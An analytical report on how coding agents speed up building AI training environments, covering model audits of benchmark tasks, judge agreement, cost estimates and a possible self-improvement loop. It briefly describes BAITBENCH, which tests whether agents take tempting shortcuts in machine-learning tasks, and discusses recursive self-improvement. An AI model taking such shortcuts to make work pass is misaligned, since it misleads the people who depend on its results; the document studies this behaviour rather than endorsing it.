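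Tu and colleagues attribute such oversights to task authors' attachment to their own solutions. An author who knows that the answer is a list of names may not notice that the instructions ask for something else. In a bioinformatics task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts who had re-reviewed the benchmark did not.

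The five models together inspected 50 bioinformatics tasks in under 12 minutes for less than $15. They also reported many things that the experts hadn't. Tu and colleagues went through 272 such reports in under an hour and found 24 likely faults, which came down to five separate problems. That is at most about 13 seconds per report, enough to read a claim and glance at the evidence but not to rerun the code. The price of a model's review is low, but it doesn't include confirming each report and repairing the task.

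Models agree with people more often when the models judge attempts against clear criteria. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether an agent had completed steps in healthcare administration. Two people reviewed each of 60 decisions without seeing the model's verdict. They agreed with each other 93.3% of the time, and with the model just as often. For this narrow job, the model was about as reliable as another human reviewer, though it didn't have to decide whether the criteria were right.

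A model can agree with a human checker on most outputs and still accept some bad work. *D3-Gym* (2026), which presents a collection of scientific data tasks, compared GPT-5.2's verdicts on 52 outputs with one researcher's. The two agreed on 48, and in the other four the model rejected work that the researcher had accepted. The paper concludes that the model doesn't let bad work through, but its figures imply that the researcher rejected only about 21 outputs. With no false acceptances in 21 cases, the true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 13%.

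### Faults that every model misses

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether agents take tempting shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the agents' behaviour. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On one type of task, where the right conclusion was that the data contained no useful signal, they agreed on 86.4% of runs but kappa was only 0.52. Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of these runs.

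The researchers also had people label a small number of runs, mostly difficult ones. Of 23 cases where the two models agreed, the human label matched theirs in only 18. In the other five, models from two different companies gave the same apparently wrong verdict. The sample is small and deliberately hard, so it doesn't give an overall error rate, but it does show that agreement between models is weak evidence on difficult runs, where a builder would most want a second opinion.

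Tu and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether different models miss the same faults. Experts had found 24 faults in the bioinformatics tasks. The five models fully identified 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13 of them. If their misses were independent, the chance that all five would miss a given fault would be

(16/24) × (15/24) × (13/24) × (12/24) × (11/24) ≈ 5%,

or about one fault out of 24. They actually missed four. With numbers this small the difference could be partly luck, but it is what one would expect if some faults are hard for every model. The models did come close on three of the four, so a person reading their reports might have found the remaining error.

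The problem may be worse when one model writes a task and a similar one checks it, because both are likely to fill gaps in the instructions the same way, while a human solver could read them differently. The agent that wrote the Django verifier had a related problem when it tested its own work, since its trial repair changed the same file that its rule allowed. Reflection hides the reference solution from the judge, which should reduce this effect but can't remove assumptions the models share from training. None of these audits measured whether a model misses more faults in tasks written by itself or a similar model.

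### Throwing tasks away or repairing them

Whether human checking limits production depends largely on what a builder does with doubtful tasks. Reflection discards repository tasks that fail its checks. A builder with plenty of cheap candidates can discard many sound tasks this way, because each one wastes only a few dollars of computing. The CodeMidas comparison of filtered and unfiltered tasks suggests that this filtering works. Models have probably already taken over most of the checking for tasks of this kind.

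A company that sells hand-made tasks can't discard them so easily. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and at Mechanize a rejected task can mean a lost week. The engineer has to find the fault, correct it and run the agents again. If a model reports the fault, the engineer still has to do the last two steps.

Discarding doubtful tasks can also remove useful ones. For command-line work, Reflection removed every task that a strong model failed to solve within a set number of attempts, though the company acknowledges that such failures don't prove a task impossible. The rule saves people from checking the most difficult tasks, but it also discards the ones that could teach the model something it can't yet do.

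## How much faster the whole process becomes

Coding agents speed up some parts of environment building much more than others, so a tenfold speedup in one part doesn't make the whole process ten times faster. None of the sources cited here compares the hours needed to build the same environments with and without agents. A builder can still estimate the overall speedup from the parts and compare it with studies of other software work.

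### Adding up the parts

Suppose that part i of the work takes a share s_i of the original time and that agents make it a_i times faster. The overall speed-up is

S = 1 / Σ (s_i / a_i).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The example below uses invented figures for an engineer who needs 40 hours to build a task without agents.

| Work | Share of time | Hours without agents | Speed-up | Hours with agents |
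|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software set-up | 40% | 16 | 10× | 1.6 |
| Task and verifier writing | 15% | 6 | 2× | 3.0 |
| Expert judgement | 15% | 6 | 1.2× | 5.0 |
| Exploit hunting | 10% | 4 | 3× | 1.3 |
| Human checking | 20% | 8 | 1× | 8.0 |
| Whole task | 100% | 40 | 2.1× | 18.9 |

The engineer finishes about twice as fast, even though the largest part of the work became ten times faster. Checking now takes 42% of the time, up from 20%.

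Eliminating the remaining set-up time would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.1 to 2.3, while halving the checking time would raise it to 2.7. But checking could take longer than before, because the engineer has to understand the agent's code and look for faults that a person wouldn't have introduced, such as a fake package. If checking time grew from 8 hours to 12, the overall speed-up would fall to 1.7.

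The overall speed-up also depends on the kind of task. Legal tasks need little software but a lot of a lawyer's time. If set-up takes 5% of the time, writing 15%, expert judgement 50%, exploit hunting 5% and checking 25%, the same speed-ups make the whole process only 1.3 times faster.

### What happens to the saved time

The formula applies when the engineer makes the same task as before, but the engineer can also use the 21 saved hours to build a second task or make the first one harder. If all the saved time goes into harder tasks, as may be happening at Mechanize, a count of finished tasks will show no gain from agents.

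Adding tasks doesn't improve a model proportionally. Nearly doubling the number of filtered CodeMidas tasks raised the DeepSWE score by only 2.6 points.

Rejected work also reduces the gain. If agents make each attempt 2.1 times faster but the share of tasks that pass the final review falls from 80% to 60%, the number of accepted tasks per hour rises only 1.6-fold. Rejected work matters less for automatic pipelines, which can turn extra speed into extra tasks fairly directly. Kourabi and Patel describe one such pipeline, SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336 tasks, or fewer than 5%.

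The formula counts only hours of work, so it leaves out the wait for rollouts after each correction, which faster code writing doesn't shorten.

### What a task costs, and what training on it costs

Making tasks cheaper to build matters most to a laboratory when building is a large part of the cost of using them. Barber and Denain report prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Interviewees had heard of prices of $20,000 for especially complex software tasks, but considered them rare. Two founders estimated that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use.

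These prices may not include the environment. According to Kourabi and Patel, laboratories buy a copy of a website once and reuse it for later models. If a $20,000 copy supports 200 tasks, it adds about $100 to the cost of each.

Erdil and colleagues estimated in August 2025 that a laboratory would soon spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. Their calculation has five steps:

1. A rollout on a current training task produced about 100,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 on the older SWE-bench Verified.
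2. Rollouts were growing about fivefold a year, so they would soon reach 500,000 tokens.
3. At $15 per million tokens, the price that the developer xAI charged for output from its model Grok 4, a rollout would cost $7.50.
4. With 64 rollouts per task, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, one training run would cost $480 per task.
5. A laboratory would use each task about five times across research and production runs, which gives $2,400.

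They concluded that paying $100 for a task and then spending $2,400 training on it makes little sense, because a bad task wastes the compute. They expected labs to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

Several of these assumptions look high for at least some developers. Xiaomi's 2026 training run used 16 rollouts per prompt. At that number, with 100,000 tokens per rollout and the same price and reuse, the computing would cost $120 per task, a twentieth of the estimate. Xiaomi's rollouts are longer than 100,000 tokens, though probably not twenty times longer, and Xiaomi may train differently from the largest American laboratories.

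The price per token is also debatable. Part of a rollout is text that the model reads, such as files and error messages, and providers usually charge less for that than for text the model writes. The price also includes the provider's profit. Erdil and colleagues use the full price because a company could sell the same computing to customers. That is reasonable if customers would buy the computing, but otherwise the true cost is lower.

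Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a lower estimate in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Mechanize's 64 rollouts per use and five uses give 320 rollouts, which is within his range, so the two estimates differ mainly in the price of a rollout. Greenblatt still thought laboratories could justify spending a lot on each environment, because he considered it reasonable to spend about as much on a task as on the computing used to train on it.

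The prices from early 2026 are mostly below the few thousand dollars that Erdil and colleagues predicted. But the interviews took place only about halfway through the forecast's one-year window, so the forecast may have come true later. Barber and Denain repeat the $2,400 figure, but they take it from Mechanize, so it isn't independent support.

The difference in computing costs affects how much a laboratory gains from agents. Suppose a task costs $1,000 to build and agents cut this by a factor of 2.1, to about $470. If computing costs $2,400, the total falls from $3,400 to about $2,870, a saving of only 15%. If computing costs $120, the total falls from $1,120 to about $590, a saving of nearly half. Under Mechanize's assumptions, the laboratory should probably use the savings to buy better tasks rather than to reduce its spending. This conclusion suits a company that sells expensive tasks,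 but it follows if the computing estimate is right.

### Evidence from other software work

Companies have measured what happens when AI speeds up code writing but people still have to check the result. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a customer-support software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

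Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold, with the rest of the increase coming from changes across the whole company. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

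The extra work fell on reviewers. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company mostly closed the gap by having people check less:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
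| Automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved many more without comment. The company therefore did less human checking for each change, which is not a speedup in the sense of the formula.

This didn't visibly harm quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. Environment builders have even more reason for caution, because a faulty verifier can give wrong rewards for a whole training run without any error message, whereas a faulty change to a product may cause a crash or a customer complaint.

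Automatic review doesn't necessarily make the work easier for human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public repositories from AI developers and projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

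*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains from code to finished software among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

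| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every stage toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work that AI speeds up less, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and at 0 the two are needed in fixed proportions.

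A simple version of such a model gives both inputs equal weight:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Here X is the work arriving from the earlier stage, H is human effort, and the exponents follow from an elasticity of 0.25. If both start at 1 and X grows without limit while H stays the same, the output Y rises only to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The speed-up formula for environment building assumes an elasticity of 0, because each task needs a fixed amount of checking however easy the code becomes to write. The estimate of 0.25 is close enough to 0 to suggest that this assumption is reasonable for software.

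Counting releases may understate the gain, since a team can put more features into each release instead of releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also found no increase in the total use of new apps in four app marketplaces. That result is weaker evidence about environments, because a new app has to find users, while an environment company usually builds for a customer who has already asked for tasks.

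Neither study observed people building environments. To test the speedup directly, researchers would give engineers a list of task ideas, randomly choose which ones they build with agents, and record the hours until independent reviewers, who don't know which tasks involved agents, accept each task. They would also need to train a model on both groups of tasks, because a fault that reviewers miss can still harm training.

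### Gradual help or a self-reinforcing loop

The speed-up may grow if better models build better environments and those environments train still better models. Greenblatt considered this feedback loop in September 2025 and expected it to happen gradually.

He argued that agents will help people build mediocre environments before agents can build good ones alone. Their contribution should therefore grow gradually, and he saw no reason to expect a threshold after which progress suddenly accelerates. He also thought that better environments had already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would help sustain the existing trend rather than add to it. He accepted that a loop could eventually speed up overall progress, but didn't expect it to have much effect soon.

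In a footnote, he guessed that agents could build environments mostly on their own, with people only offering suggestions, in about three years, which would be 2028. He estimated, with question marks, that engineers need a few days to make a new class of high-quality environments. An agent would therefore have to complete tasks that take a person 24 working hours, and succeed at least 80% of the time.

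His measure comes from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as how long human experts need for tasks that the agent should complete with a given reliability. By May 2026, METR had put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The model's 80% horizon is shorter because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

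Even so, the trend suggests an earlier date than Greenblatt's. Horizons have been doubling about every four months. At that rate, an agent with an 80% horizon of three hours would reach 24 hours in three doublings, or one year. If its horizon were only one hour, it would take about 18 months. Starting in mid-2026, it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2027 in either case.

However, some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons was easy, and the same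 pace may be harder to maintain on the way to 24 hours.

Real work may also be harder than METR's test tasks. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models on the company's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts from METR's chart implied. Building environments involves debugging, unclear requirements and waiting for rollouts, so it probably resembles this internal work more than tests with clear pass or fail results.

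METR has since tried a task close to environment building. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

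An evaluation, like a training task, needs an assignment and a reliable way to score it, so this is evidence against the idea that agents will soon invent good environments alone. It matters less for producing more tasks of a known kind, which agents already do well. METR's researchers may also expect more from a new evaluation than a builder expects from an ordinary training task.

The strongest evidence for a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though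 that estimate is very uncertain, and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

METR also saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. This matters because a shortage of good environments would be a shortage of data. But METR's view of possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

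Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away. He writes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's figure is right, Greenblatt underestimated the pace. The report still fits Greenblatt's description of how AI helps, since researchers at Anthropic mainly use it as an assistant, not a replacement. But METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

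Individual gains are much larger than overall gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive, on average. METR treats these informal answers as very weak evidence. Even taken literally, they could be consistent with an overall speed-up of about 2, which is what the formula gives if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. This calculation is only a rough guide, because progress also depends on experiments that need computing time.

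The doubling covers Anthropic's model development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much faster the company builds environments. For environment building to sustain a feedback loop, agents would have to speed up the parts that still depend on people. In the invented example, even if agents made set-up, writing and exploit hunting instant, the engineer would still spend 5 hours on expert judgement and 8 on checking, so the process could never become more than about 3.1 times faster. If each new model also halved the time for judgement and checking, there would be no such limit.

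A model can turn a problem into a useful task without solving it. It may only need to understand the field well enough to state the problem and recognise a correct answer. After training on such tasks, the model could understand more and write harder ones, and the process could repeat. This is plausible in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can confirm the answer. In law or medicine, a model that misunderstands the field may write a task with the wrong answer, train on it, and carry the mistake into the next round.
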